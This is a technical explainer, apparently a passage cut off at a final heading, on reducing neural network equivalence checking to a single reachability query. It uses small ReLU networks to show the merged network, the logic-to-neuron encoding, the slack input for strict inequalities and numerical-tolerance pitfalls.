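# Reducing neural network equivalence checking to a reachability query

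## Equivalence, verification queries and reachability

Neural network equivalence checking is the problem of deciding whether two neural networks give the same output on every allowed input. It is a branch of neural network verification, the attempt to prove what a trained network does over a whole range of inputs, which ordinary testing only samples. Many verification tools answer only one narrow kind of question about a single network. Joining two networks into one larger network, whose output depends on whether the originals agree, makes it possible to check them with such a tool.

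### Why anyone compares two networks

Usually one network is meant to replace the other. A large network may need more memory or power than a phone or a flight computer has, so engineers compress it. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) names compression as the main use of equivalence checking. Quantization stores weights and intermediate values as low-precision integers instead of floating-point numbers, which *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes as adding some noise to the network. Pruning removes parts that contribute little. In distillation, a small network learns to imitate a large one. Developers also retrain networks already in service, for instance to make them withstand manipulated inputs, a motive that *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and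 colleagues, 2022) lists beside distillation. The old network has passed its tests, and its owners want those results to hold for the new one.

Equivalence checking is also useful in interpretability research. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares a full model with a candidate circuit, a part of the model that is supposed to account for some behaviour, and requires their outputs to stay within a fixed tolerance of each other.

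Benchmark accuracy, the usual evidence that a replacement network is good enough, is weak evidence because it counts only how many answers are right. If compression spoils 50 correct answers in a thousand and repairs 50 wrong ones, accuracy does not change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) documented this problem in language models. Six quantization schemes changed accuracy by 2% or less, yet five of them flipped many individual answers, up to 13.6%. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 published comparisons and found 145 in which the model scored exactly the same as its baseline. In 128 of those, the two models got different items right.

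Singh's statistical remedy is to declare a margin in advance and test on enough items to show that the accuracy difference lies within it. This supports a claim about average accuracy but provides no certainty about any particular input, and for a collision-avoidance controller the particular input may be what matters. Formal equivalence checking aims to guarantee equivalence for every input in a stated set.

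### ReLU networks and a running example

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and then applies an activation function. In a ReLU network, this function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output neurons compute a weighted sum plus a bias but don't apply ReLU. The size of a network is its total number of neurons. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) includes the input nodes in that total. Some authors leave them out, so counts of the same network can differ by the number of inputs.

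The input set X contains the inputs for which a claim is supposed to hold. X is often a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each input coordinate. With a single coordinate, the box is an interval.

Two very small networks will serve as the running example. Each has one input, two hidden neurons and one output, so each has size 4:

N1(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

N2(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1

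N1 computes the absolute value |x| everywhere, since one of its two terms is always zero and the other is |x|. When x is at least −1, the second ReLU in N2 has a non-negative argument and returns x + 1, so N2(x) = ReLU(2x) − x. This equals 2x − x = x for positive x and 0 − x = −x for negative x, so N2 also computes |x| on the interval [−1, 1]. Below −1, both of N2's hidden neurons output zero and only the bias of 1 remains, so at x = −2, N2 gives 1 while N1 gives 2.

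The weights give almost no indication of this. N1 uses input weights 1 and −1 with no biases, while N2 uses 2 and 1 with two biases, so comparing parameters one by one would suggest that the networks have little in common.

The third network, N2′, is N2 with the weight 2 rounded to 1.9, as a crude quantization might do:

N2′(x) = ReLU(1.9x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1

For x between −1 and 0, the rounded weight has no effect because that neuron outputs zero. For positive x, the output drops from x to 0.9x. The gap is 0.1x, which is largest at x = 1 on [−1, 1].

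| x | N1(x) | N2(x) | N2′(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

### Three meanings of "equivalent"

Two networks are exactly equivalent on an input set X if N1(x) = N2(x) for every x in X. A claim of equivalence must specify X because the same two networks can be equivalent on one set but not on another. The pair in the running example is exactly equivalent on [−1, 1] but not on [−2, 2].

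Compression rarely produces an exactly equivalent network, since rounding weights nearly always changes some output slightly. Two networks are equivalent within δ if, on every x in X, each output of one differs from the matching output of the other by at most δ. For example, N2 and N2′ are equivalent within 0.1 on [−1, 1]. Some definitions in the literature sum the differences over the outputs instead of taking the largest one. Some, including the one used by Eleftheriadis and colleagues, require the gap to be strictly below the tolerance. Under that requirement, N2 and N2′ are not equivalent within 0.1, because the gap at x = 1 is exactly 0.1.

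A classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the highest output, so its users may care only about which class it picks. Two classifiers are top-1 equivalent on X if they rank the same class first for every x in X. This definition needs a rule for ties, and a common one ranks the class with the lower index first. Teuber and colleagues recommend top-1 equivalence for classification and the tolerance notion for regression, where the output is itself the quantity of interest.

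Neither of these notions implies the other. Suppose δ = 0.1, the input set contains a single input, and the original network is a two-class classifier that outputs (0.52, 0.48) on that input. A replacement that outputs (0.48, 0.52) differs by only 0.04 in each position, which is within δ, but it predicts the other class. A replacement that outputs (0.90, 0.10) predicts the same class but differs by 0.38 in each position, which exceeds δ.

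The first failure can occur only when the original's top output leads another output by at most 2δ, since shifting each output by at most δ cannot overturn a larger lead, or margin. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) relates the number of changed decisions to how many margins lie near zero. The second failure also occurs in practice. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) used 4-bit quantization on models that answer questions about images. Only 265 of 9,000 answers flipped, but the underlying yes/no scores could still shift toward those the model produces when it receives averaged image data.

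Tolerances also add up over repeated updates. Rounding the weight again, from 1.9 to 1.8, gives a network that is within 0.1 of N2′ on [−1, 1] but only within 0.2 of N2. If every update preserves exact equivalence, the final network is exactly equivalent to the original, however many updates there are. The same is true of top-1 equivalence, given a fixed rule for ties.

### Verification queries and reachability queries

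A verification query consists of a network N and a property P, which is a condition on an input x and an output y. The query is satisfiable (SAT) if there are an x and a y such that N(x) = y and P(x, y) holds, and unsatisfiable (UNSAT) otherwise. The property may combine several conditions with "and" and "or". For example, one could ask whether some x in [−1, 1] makes the output of N2 fall either between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.5 and 0.75. This query is satisfiable, since x = 0.6 meets the condition. If the output instead had to be between 1.2 and 1.5, the query would be unsatisfiable, since |x| never exceeds 1 on that interval.

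In the simplest case, a reachability query, the network has a single output and the question is whether N(x) ≥ 0 for some x in X. Elsewhere "reachability" often means computing the largest and smallest values of the output on X, but Isac and colleagues use the yes/no form for their reduction. Fixing the threshold at 0 loses no generality, because the output bias can absorb any other threshold. For example, to check whether N2 can reach 0.95 on [−1, 1], we subtract 0.95 from its output bias, leaving 0.05, and check whether the changed network can reach 0. It can, for instance at x = 1.

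Every reachability query is a verification query whose property is "x is in X and y ≥ 0". Conversely, Isac and colleagues prove that a verification query whose property combines linear equations and inequalities can be converted into a reachability query on an enlarged network. Equivalence checking can use the same construction.

### Proving a claim about all inputs by searching for one

Equivalence is a claim about all inputs in X, whereas both kinds of query test whether one suitable input exists, so the claim must be negated first. The claim "N1(x) = N2(x) for every x in X" is false exactly when X contains a counterexample, an input on which at least one output of N1 differs from the matching output of N2. Eleftheriadis and colleagues give a solver the statement that a counterexample exists and conclude that the networks are equivalent if the solver finds it unsatisfiable. For equivalence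 within δ, a counterexample is an input on which some output differs by more than δ, and for top-1 equivalence it is an input on which the two networks rank different classes first.

An UNSAT result therefore means that the property holds. The field's annual tool competition follows the same convention. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that each competition specification describes a counterexample, and that a tool proves the property by showing that the specification is unsatisfiable.

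Failing to find a counterexample proves that none exists only if the search was exhaustive, a condition that *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) states for its own closeness check. On the interval [−1.001, 1], N1 and N2 disagree only below −1, which is about one two-thousandth of the interval. A thousand random tests would miss that region about 61% of the time, and the networks would look identical. A verifier has to cover the whole interval, for instance by splitting it into pieces and proving a bound on each. A verification tool is sound if its SAT and UNSAT answers are always correct, and complete if it always finishes with an answer. SobolBox, one of the 2026 competition entries, uses sampling and optimization, and its developer describes its UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

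A counterexample is easier to check than an UNSAT answer. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running both networks on it, while an UNSAT answer depends on the whole search being correct. The competition's scoring reflects this difference. When tools contradict each other, the tool that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

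Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that many solvers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, although the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. In the running example, N1 and N2 agree on all of [−1, 1] over the reals, but they can differ in standard 64-bit arithmetic. For x = 10⁻²⁰, N1 returns 10⁻²⁰. In N2, the sum x + 1 rounds to 1, the tiny first term is lost to rounding when the computer subtracts that 1 from it, and the final result is 0. A proof of exact equivalence over the reals therefore does not guarantee bit-identical outputs, and for deployed networks it is usually more sensible to claim equivalence within a small positive δ.

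Some researchers object that a claim about all inputs is too strict to be useful. A single bad input makes it false, however rare such inputs are, and the verdict is the same whether a replacement deviates on 0.5% of inputs or 10%. Li and colleagues therefore certify only that the outputs stay within the tolerance on at least a chosen proportion of X. On [−2, 2], N1 and N2 would pass at any proportion up to 75%, since they agree from −1 upwards. This weaker guarantee is reasonable when failures do little harm and nobody is choosing the inputs, but it is a poor choice when an adversary might look for inputs in the remaining quarter.

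The strict version still needs a tool that accepts two networks. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries, assumed a single network with one input and one output. Roy and colleagues report that users worked around this by merging their model files before verification. Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks and mentions equivalence after retraining or quantization as a use. But a tool that answers only reachability queries still needs a merged network, which must output a single number.

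## Building the combined network and its equality test

The combined network begins with complete copies of N1 and N2 that receive the same input. A few comparison neurons after the copies turn the two outputs into a single number, which is at least 0 exactly when the outputs are equal. The copying comes from work by control engineers, who wanted to measure how much a compressed network differs from its original, and the comparing comes from work by verification researchers, who wanted to reduce every verification query to the simplest kind.

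### Copying both networks into one

Suppose that N1 and N2 have equally many inputs, outputs and layers. (If one of them has fewer layers, extra layers that pass values on unchanged can make up the difference.) The weights of a layer form a matrix with one row per neuron, and each row lists the weights on that neuron's incoming values. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, describe how to join the matrices of two networks, and Mo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation*, give a shorter version for networks of equal depth. The recipe is:

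- In the first layer, put the rows of N1's matrix above the rows of N2's. Every neuron then reads the same input x.
- In each later layer, up to and including the two output layers, put N1's matrix in the upper left corner of a larger matrix and N2's in the lower right corner, and fill the rest with zeros. The result is a block-diagonal matrix, and its zeros mean that no value passes from one copy to the other.
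- Add one more layer with the matrix [I, −I], where I is the identity matrix. This layer has no biases and no activation function. It subtracts each output of N2 from the matching output of N1.

The biases of the copied layers are stacked vertically. Mo and colleagues write even the first layer as a block-diagonal matrix, which acts on two copies of x and gives the same values.

The merged network outputs N1(x) − N2(x) for every x. The proof shows by induction that each layer of the merged network holds the values of that layer in N1, followed by the values of that layer in N2. In the first layer, the upper rows compute N1's weighted sums from x and the lower rows compute N2's. ReLU acts on each number separately, so it doesn't mix them. If the claim is true for one layer, then in the next layer the zeros in the upper rows cancel everything that comes from N2, so these rows compute what N1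 would. Similarly, the lower rows compute what N2 would. The output layers therefore hold N1(x) followed by N2(x), and multiplying by [I, −I] gives the difference.

In the running example, the stacked first layer has the weights 1, −1, 2 and 1 and the biases 0, 0, 0 and 1. Its four neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(2x) and ReLU(x + 1). The next layer has the rows (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) with biases 0 and 1, which reproduce N1(x) and N2(x). After the subtraction, the output is

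D(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x + 1) − 1.

At x = 0.5 this is 0.5 + 0 − 1 + 1.5 − 1 = 0, and at x = −2 it is 0 + 2 − 0 + 0 − 1 = 1, which matches the values of N1 and N2 at those points.

The two networks must share one input. If each copy had its own, a solver could feed 0 to N1 and 1 to N2, get the outputs 0 and 1, and report a disagreement between two networks that are equivalent on [−1, 1]. Isac and colleagues' drawing of their two-network construction makes this mistake easy because it shows separate input nodes for the two copies, although in their text both networks receive the same x. Keeping separate inputs requires adding the condition that they are equal. The input set is then no longer a simple box, and some tools accept only boxes.

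Hardware engineers have long used the same arrangement, called a "miter", to compare two circuits. *EquivFusion* (2026) describes a tool that builds a miter from a specification and an implementation. The tool first checks that their inputs and outputs match in number, name and type, and stops with an error if they don't. It then compares the outputs either as whole words or bit by bit with XOR, which gives 1 exactly when two bits differ. Neural network outputs are often identified only by position, so whoever merges two classifiers must check that each position stands for the same class in both. Otherwise the subtraction compares scores for different classes.

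### What the subtraction layer can do by itself

N1 and N2 are exactly equivalent on X if and only if the merged network outputs zero for every x in X. Subtraction is linear, so the construction has so far added no ReLUs to those already in N1 and N2.

A tool that computes the range of a network's outputs can use D as it is. If every output of D stays between −δ and δ over X, the networks are equivalent within δ. Mo and colleagues used the range to repair a compressed network. They trained a handwritten-digit classifier with layers of 256, 64 and 10 neurons. Quantization shrank it from 855 to 226 kilobytes but lowered its accuracy from 98% to 91%. They then computed the largest differences between the two networks for ten test images and retrained the small network on its own outputs, shifted by a fraction of those differences. Before the repair, the largest difference, averaged over the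 ten digit scores, ranged from 0.42 to 0.83 across the images. Afterward it ranged from 0.06 to 0.15, and accuracy was back at 98%.

Another use is to verify a small network in place of a large one. Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, replace a controller with a smaller version, compute the largest difference ρ between the two, and widen the small network's output range to allow for ρ. Their stated result widens the range by only ρ/2 on each side, which is too little. For example, on the input set [0, 1], the outputs of N1 range from 0 to 1 and those of N2′ from 0 to 0.9, with a largest difference of 0.1. Widening the second range by 0.05 leaves out every output of N1 above 0.95, while widening it by the full 0.1 covers them all.

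In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) join networks trained separately for the same task. They hypothesize that networks that agree over a whole input domain are probably right there, since there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. To find the largest distance between two networks, they use a verifier to check whether the distance can reach a value α, and halve the remaining interval after each answer. For N1 and N2′ on [−1, 1], a search starting from the interval between 0 and 1 would find 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 unreachable and 0.0625 reachable, and would converge on 0.1.

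A reachability query, however, only checks whether a single output can be at least 0, and the difference D is unsuitable as that output. D(x) ≥ 0 means only that N1(x) is at least as large as N2(x). In the running example, D is never negative on [−2, 2]. The query is therefore satisfiable both on [−1, 1], where the networks are equivalent, and on [−2, 2], where they are not. If the networks have several outputs, D is also a list of numbers. The comparison neurons must turn this list into one number whose sign depends on whether the two networks' outputs are equal.

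### Turning a logical property into a single output

Theorem 3 of Isac and colleagues provides a general method for this. It starts from a network N, an input set X and a property φ of N's outputs. The property consists of linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". It has to be quantifier-free, which means that it contains no "for all" or "there exists" of its own. According to the theorem, there is a network N′ with a single output and one extra input s such that the following two statements are either both true or both false:

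- There is an x in X for which the outputs N(x) satisfy φ.
- There are an x in X and an s in the interval (0, 1] for which N′(x, s) ≥ 0.

The extra number s is the slack input, which the paper calls ε. It is only needed for "not", as explained below.

The proof builds N′ by adding neurons after the outputs of N, with one small group for each part of φ. Apart from a complication with s, each part gets a neuron whose value is at least 0 if that part is true and negative if it is false. The neuron for the whole of φ is the last one and the output of N′. N itself doesn't change, so the method also works when N uses other activation functions, such as the sigmoid.

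The simplest part is a single inequality, c₁y₁ + … + cₖyₖ + b ≥ 0, where y₁ to yₖ are the outputs of N. A neuron with weights c₁ to cₖ, bias b and no activation function computes the left-hand side, so the inequality holds exactly when the neuron's output is at least 0. For example, if the condition is that an output y is at most 0.25, the weight on y is −1 and the bias is 0.25.

For "and", suppose that two neurons with values a and b already represent two parts of the property. The new neuron computes

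−ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b).

The value −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) is at least 0 exactly when both conditions are true, meaning a and b are both at least 0. In that case both ReLUs return 0, so the value is 0. If one of them is negative, say a, then the first term is negative and the second is never positive, so the value is negative. Adding a and b would not work. With a = 3 and b = −2, the sum is 1, as if both conditions were true, whereas the formula gives −2. The ReLUs discard the amount by which a condition succeeds, so it can't make up for another condition's failure.

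The same proof covers any number of conditions, with one ReLU term for each.

An older way to express "and" uses the smaller of the two numbers, because min(a, b) ≥ 0 exactly when both are at least 0. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, encode "or" as a maximum and "and" as a minimum, using max-pooling units, which output the largest of their inputs. They also show how to replace a maximum with ReLUs: max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − l) + l, where l is a lower bound on b. This bound has to be computed beforehand, while the formula of Isac and colleagues doesn't need one. However, the minimum preserves the margin by which a property holds, while theirs returns 0 whenever the property holds.

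### Strict inequalities and the slack input

"Not" is harder because the opposite of a ≥ 0 is a < 0, and a reachability query can't directly express a strict inequality. The output of a ReLU network is continuous in its inputs, so if it is at least 0 at x = −0.1, −0.01, −0.001 and so on, it must also be at least 0 at x = 0. So no ReLU network with x as its only input can have an output that is at least 0 exactly where x < 0.

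The slack input avoids this problem. The new neuron computes −s − a, where s can take any value in (0, 1]. If a < 0, setting s to the smaller of −a and 1 makes −s − a at least 0. Conversely, if −s − a ≥ 0 for some positive s, then a ≤ −s < 0. So a is negative exactly when some allowed s makes −s − a at least 0. If the property contains several strict inequalities, one slack input is enough, since the smallest of the required values works for all of them. The slack input is needed near the end of the network, and a chain of ReLU neurons can carry it there because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged.

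Isac and colleagues illustrate the method with the property "y₁ > 0 and y₁ ≥ y₂". The strict inequality y₁ > 0 becomes y₁ − s, and y₁ ≥ y₂ becomes y₁ − y₂, so the final output is −ReLU(s − y₁) − ReLU(y₂ − y₁). The property is true for y₁ = 0.3 and y₂ = 0.1, but the output depends on s: it is −0.7 when s = 1 and 0 when s = 0.2. The solver only has to find one value of s that makes the output 0.

This also reveals a gap in the published proof. With s = 1, the neuron for "y₁ > 0" is negative although the condition is true. This is harmless unless something negates the neuron again, but the proof applies the "not" step to any part of the property, including parts that already contain s. This case is common because the proof has no separate step for "or" and treats "A or B" as "not (not A and not B)".

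On the input set [0.4, 0.6], N1's output also lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so no input satisfies the property "the output is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1". At x = 0.5, the two inequalities have the values a = 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 and b = 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. With s = 1, each inner "not" gives −1 + 0.4 = −0.6, the "and" gives −1.2, and the outer "not" gives −1 + 1.2 = 0.2. The constructed network's output is positive, so the query is satisfiable when it should not be.

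A simple repair is to use the standard rules of logic to move every "not" inwards until it applies only to single inequalities, and to give "or" its own neuron with the value max(a, b). The slack then enters only at the single inequalities, where a value of at least 0 always means that the strict inequality is true. "And" and "or" preserve this. Conversely, if the property is true at some x, a small enough s gives every true inequality a value of at least 0, so the final output is also at least 0. The theorem therefore still holds, with a slightly different N′. The equality test is unaffected because it uses neither "or" nor "not".

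### The equality test

Let y1 and y2 now be the outputs of N1 and N2, with one output each. The property y1 = y2 is the same as "y1 − y2 ≥ 0 and y2 − y1 ≥ 0". The two inequalities have the values a = y1 − y2 and b = y2 − y1, and the formula for "and" gives

y3 = −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) = −ReLU(y2 − y1) − ReLU(y1 − y2).

At most one of the two ReLUs is positive, and its value is then |y1 − y2|, so y3 = −|y1 − y2|. Therefore y3 is never positive, and y3 ≥ 0 exactly when y1 = y2. The combined network does not need a slack input.

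N1 in the running example uses this construction. It computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the comparison neurons apply the same formula to y1 − y2 and then negate the result.

If the networks have k outputs each, the test needs to establish k equalities at once. The "and" of all 2k inequalities is the sum of the k single tests:

y3 = −|y1₁ − y2₁| − … − |y1ₖ − y2ₖ|,

where y1ᵢ and y2ᵢ are the i-th outputs of N1 and N2. No term is positive, so the sum is 0 only if every term is 0. The absolute values are necessary here. For the outputs (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) from the earlier classifier example, the plain differences are 0.04 and −0.04. They add up to 0, as if the outputs were equal, while the test gives −0.08.

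Bunel and colleagues use the minimum for "and". For one output, this gives the same result, since the smaller of z and −z is −|z|. For several outputs, it gives the negative of the largest gap, here −0.04, instead of the negative of the total. The choice doesn't matter for exact equality, because the total is zero exactly when the largest gap is zero, but it does matter when the test allows a tolerance δ. Adding δ to the output bias turns the test into "the gap is at most δ". The sum then tests equivalence within δ as defined by the total difference, and the minimum tests it as defined by the largest difference.

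y3 can reach 0 but never exceed it, so the test is sensitive to rounding errors. Bunel and colleagues ran into a related problem on a benchmark of 500 collision-detection properties, where they translated the networks into integer programs in four ways. In three of them, the solver stopped as soon as it found a solution whose output was zero. Some of these solutions were not real counterexamples, because the large constants in the encoding made the arithmetic imprecise. The fourth version went on to minimise the output, and it decided every property correctly because it looked for a clear violation. This remedy doesn't work for y3, because a solver that maximises y3 can never get past 0 and so can't distinguish exact agreement from a gap smaller than its numerical tolerance.

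### The combined network at two inputs

The whole computation for N1 and N2 looks like this at x = 0.5 and x = −2:

| Stage | Formula | x = 0.5 | x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons of N1 | ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) | 0.5, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Hidden neurons of N2 | ReLU(2x), ReLU(x + 1) | 1, 1.5 | 0, 0 |
| Output y1 | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Output y2 | ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Comparison neurons | ReLU(y1 − y2), ReLU(y2 − y1) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
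| Output y3 | −ReLU(y1 − y2) − ReLU(y2 − y1) | 0 | −1 |

At x = 0.5 the networks agree and y3 is 0. At x = −2 they differ by 1 and y3 is −1. Over [−2, 2], y3 is x + 1 when x is below −1 and 0 otherwise. If N2′ replaces N2, y3 is still 0 between −1 and 0, but for positive x it is −0.1x, which gives −0.05 at x = 0.5.

Each comparison neuron can compute the difference as its weighted sum, with weights 1 and −1 or −1 and 1, before applying ReLU, so the subtraction needs no separate layer here.

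### Where the reduction comes from

Encoding a logical property in extra neurons predates Theorem 3. In 2017, Bunel and colleagues stated that any combination of linear inequalities can be expressed as a sequence of additional layers, and supported this with a short appendix. Their version is imprecise at the boundary, because to refute the property "the output is at least 0", they search for an output of at most 0, although an output of exactly 0 satisfies the property. The slack input exists to handle this case correctly.

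Isac and colleagues credit Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, with a similar construction, and note that it covered one specific example and had no formal proof. That paper is about shrinking networks before verification, and its method requires a network with a single output and a condition of the form "the output is greater than c". To show that other properties can be put in this form, Elboher and colleagues take a network with three outputs u, v and w and the property "v > u or v > w". They add two neurons that compute ReLU(v − u) and ReLU(v − w), and a third that adds them up. The sum is positive exactly when at least one of the inequalities holds. Here "or" is easy to encode and strict inequalities need no slack, because the target condition is also strict. They cite earlier papers for the general principle and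 treat it as familiar.

Isac and colleagues add a proof by induction for arbitrary quantifier-free linear properties, including strict ones, and a bound on the size of N′. They believe theirs is the first formal reduction. Given what Bunel and colleagues had already written, the new parts are mainly the treatment of "not" and the bound. The treatment of "not" is also the part of the proof that needs repair.

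The paper, published at the CONCUR conference in September 2023, proves its theorem for one network and mentions equivalence only in the closing section, as a possible generalisation. A few sentences and a figure there explain how to reduce the two-network query to a query about one network by combining copies of N1 and N2 and adding neurons that make y3 ≥ 0 equivalent to y1 = y2. According to the paper, the same approach extends to any finite number of networks. For three networks, for example, the output would be −|y1 − y2| − |y2 − y4|, where y4 is the output of the third.

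As their example of an equivalence query, they cite *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017). That paper studies networks whose weights and activations are mostly restricted to 1 and −1, and translates them into Boolean formulas instead of merging them. Besides compression, Narodytska and colleagues mention a less obvious reason to check equivalence, which is to find out whether the order of image transformations, such as blurring and rotation, matters. The two "networks" are then the same network behind two different preprocessing steps.

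The remark about two networks has no proof of its own, but it follows from existing results. Xiang and Shao's layer-by-layer argument shows that the side-by-side merge, without its subtraction layer, is a single network with outputs N1(x) and N2(x). Applying Theorem 3 to that network with the property y1 = y2 gives the formula for y3. The resulting reachability query is the agreement query, which is satisfiable if the two networks give equal outputs on at least one input in X, so a positive answer does not show that they are equivalent.

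## Asking for disagreement instead of agreement

On the input set [0, 1], N1 computes x and the rounded network N2′ computes 0.9x, so they agree only at x = 0. Their agreement query is still satisfiable, because y3 = −0.1x is 0 at that point. The agreement query for N1 and N2, which agree on all of [0, 1], is satisfiable too. A SAT answer therefore can't distinguish networks that agree on every input from networks that agree on only one. An UNSAT answer proves that the networks differ on every input, but few people who compress a network want to know that.

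Isac and colleagues propose the test y3 ≥ 0 for proving equivalence, but it can only find an input on which the outputs match. An equivalence check must instead search for a disagreement, meaning an x in X that gives y1 ≠ y2. The networks are equivalent exactly when this query is UNSAT.

| Networks | Input set | Agreement query | Disagreement query | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 and N2 | [−1, 1] | SAT | UNSAT | yes |
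| N1 and N2 | [−2, 2] | SAT | SAT | no |
| N1 and N2′ | [0, 1] | SAT | SAT | no |
| N1 and N2′ | [0.5, 1] | UNSAT | SAT | no |

Only the disagreement column tracks the last one.

### Building the disagreement query

Since y3 ≥ 0 exactly when the outputs are equal, they differ exactly when y3 < 0. This inequality is strict, so it needs the slack input s from Theorem 3, which can take any value in (0, 1]. The rule for "not" turns y3 into −s − y3, and the new output is

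y4 = |y1 − y2| − s = ReLU(y1 − y2) + ReLU(y2 − y1) − s.

The two comparison neurons stay the same except that the signs of their output weights change, and s enters with weight −1. The flaw in the published proof does not affect this construction, because it appears only when "not" acts on a part that already contains s, and y3 does not contain s.

The networks are equivalent on X exactly when no x in X and s in (0, 1] give y4 ≥ 0. Suppose the networks differ at some x in X, and let g = |y1 − y2| > 0. Then s = min(g, 1) lies in (0, 1] and gives y4 = g − s ≥ 0, so the query is satisfiable. Conversely, if y4 ≥ 0 for some x and s, then |y1 − y2| ≥ s > 0, so the networks differ at x. For networks with several outputs, the sum of the absolute differences replaces |y1 − y2|, and the proof is the same.

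For N1 and N2′ at x = 1, the gap is 0.1, so any s up to 0.1 makes y4 non-negative. For N1 and N2 on [−1, 1], y4 = −s for every x, which is always negative. The upper limit of 1 on s only keeps the input set bounded, and any other positive number would do.

### Why zero must stay out of the interval

For equivalent networks, y4 gets arbitrarily close to 0 as s shrinks but never reaches it. Whether the query is SAT or UNSAT therefore depends on excluding 0, and many tools can't represent an excluded endpoint.

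If a tool closes the interval to [0, 1], it can choose s = 0. Then y4 = |y1 − y2|, which is at least 0 for any two networks on any input, so the query is always satisfiable. Tools that describe the input set by a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate close the interval automatically. The specification language used for the complexity results in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) has only non-strict inequalities, so it can't express s > 0 either. Agate, a 2026 competition entrant listed by Ladner and colleagues, combines a network and its specification into a single model, much as the reduction does, but its parser did not support strict inequalities at the time.

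A tool that works with suprema (least upper bounds) has the same problem. If X is closed and bounded, the supremum of y4 is the largest gap between the networks, which is 0 for an equivalent pair and positive for any other, so every pair passes a test for whether the supremum is at least 0. Isac and colleagues avoid this by requiring that some input achieve a value of at least 0. A tool that computes the supremum exactly could check whether it is greater than 0, but then the slack input is unnecessary, because the tool could maximise the gap directly.

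The third difficulty is numerical error. Suppose a tool accepts any output down to −τ, for some small τ > 0. For two identical networks, y4 = −s, so the tool accepts every s ≤ τ. Isac and colleagues suggest relaxing verification queries in just this way, because the complexity is known for the version with an error tolerance. The relaxed query is a meaningful approximation for most properties, but for the disagreement query the answer becomes "yes" for all pairs of networks.

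Such tolerances are normal practice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports a second set of scores with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, because the same counterexample can produce slightly different outputs on different hardware. In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on inputs, because relaxing the constraints can make an unsatisfiable instance satisfiable. They kept a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on outputs. A counterexample that satisfies the output condition only within this margin earns full points, but it can't be used against a tool that answered UNSAT. If someone submitted y4 for two identical networks as a benchmark, any x together with s = 0.00005 would earn full points.

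Errors of this kind also occur outside contrived queries. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) attributes many of the incorrect answers it found mainly to numerical tolerance limits. Teuber and colleagues noticed in 2021 that equivalence checking is especially prone to such errors. When one network is a truncated copy of the other, matching neurons switch on at almost the same threshold. If rounding moves a neuron's threshold from 0.50003 to 0.5, for example, the solver has to examine the sliver between the two values, where one copy of the neuron is active and the other is not. Linear programming solvers, which optimise a linear quantity under linear constraints, tend to be unreliable on such tiny regions. Teuber and colleagues therefore discarded a region only after an exact solver, which computes with fractions, had confirmed at least once that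 it was empty.

Some tools let the user state the strict condition without a slack input. Eleftheriadis and colleagues gave the formula y1 ≠ y2 to Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical formulas with arithmetic, and it correctly returned UNSAT for every pair of identical networks they tried. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB also has a "not equal" sign, and Roy and colleagues make the user declare which kind of numbers the query uses. This choice can change the answer. The disagreement query for N1 and N2 on [−1, 1] is unsatisfiable over the real numbers but satisfiable in 64-bit arithmetic because of rounding.

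Floating-point formats also offer a way to remove the strict inequality. *DNNV* (2021), which describes a framework for rewriting verification problems, turns "less than c" into "at most the largest representable number below c". Applying this to the slack input replaces s > 0 with s ≥ 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, roughly the smallest positive 64-bit floating-point number. The step is valid if the solver models floating-point arithmetic exactly, but it doesn't help with a solver that tolerates errors of 10⁻⁶.

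### Fixing a tolerance

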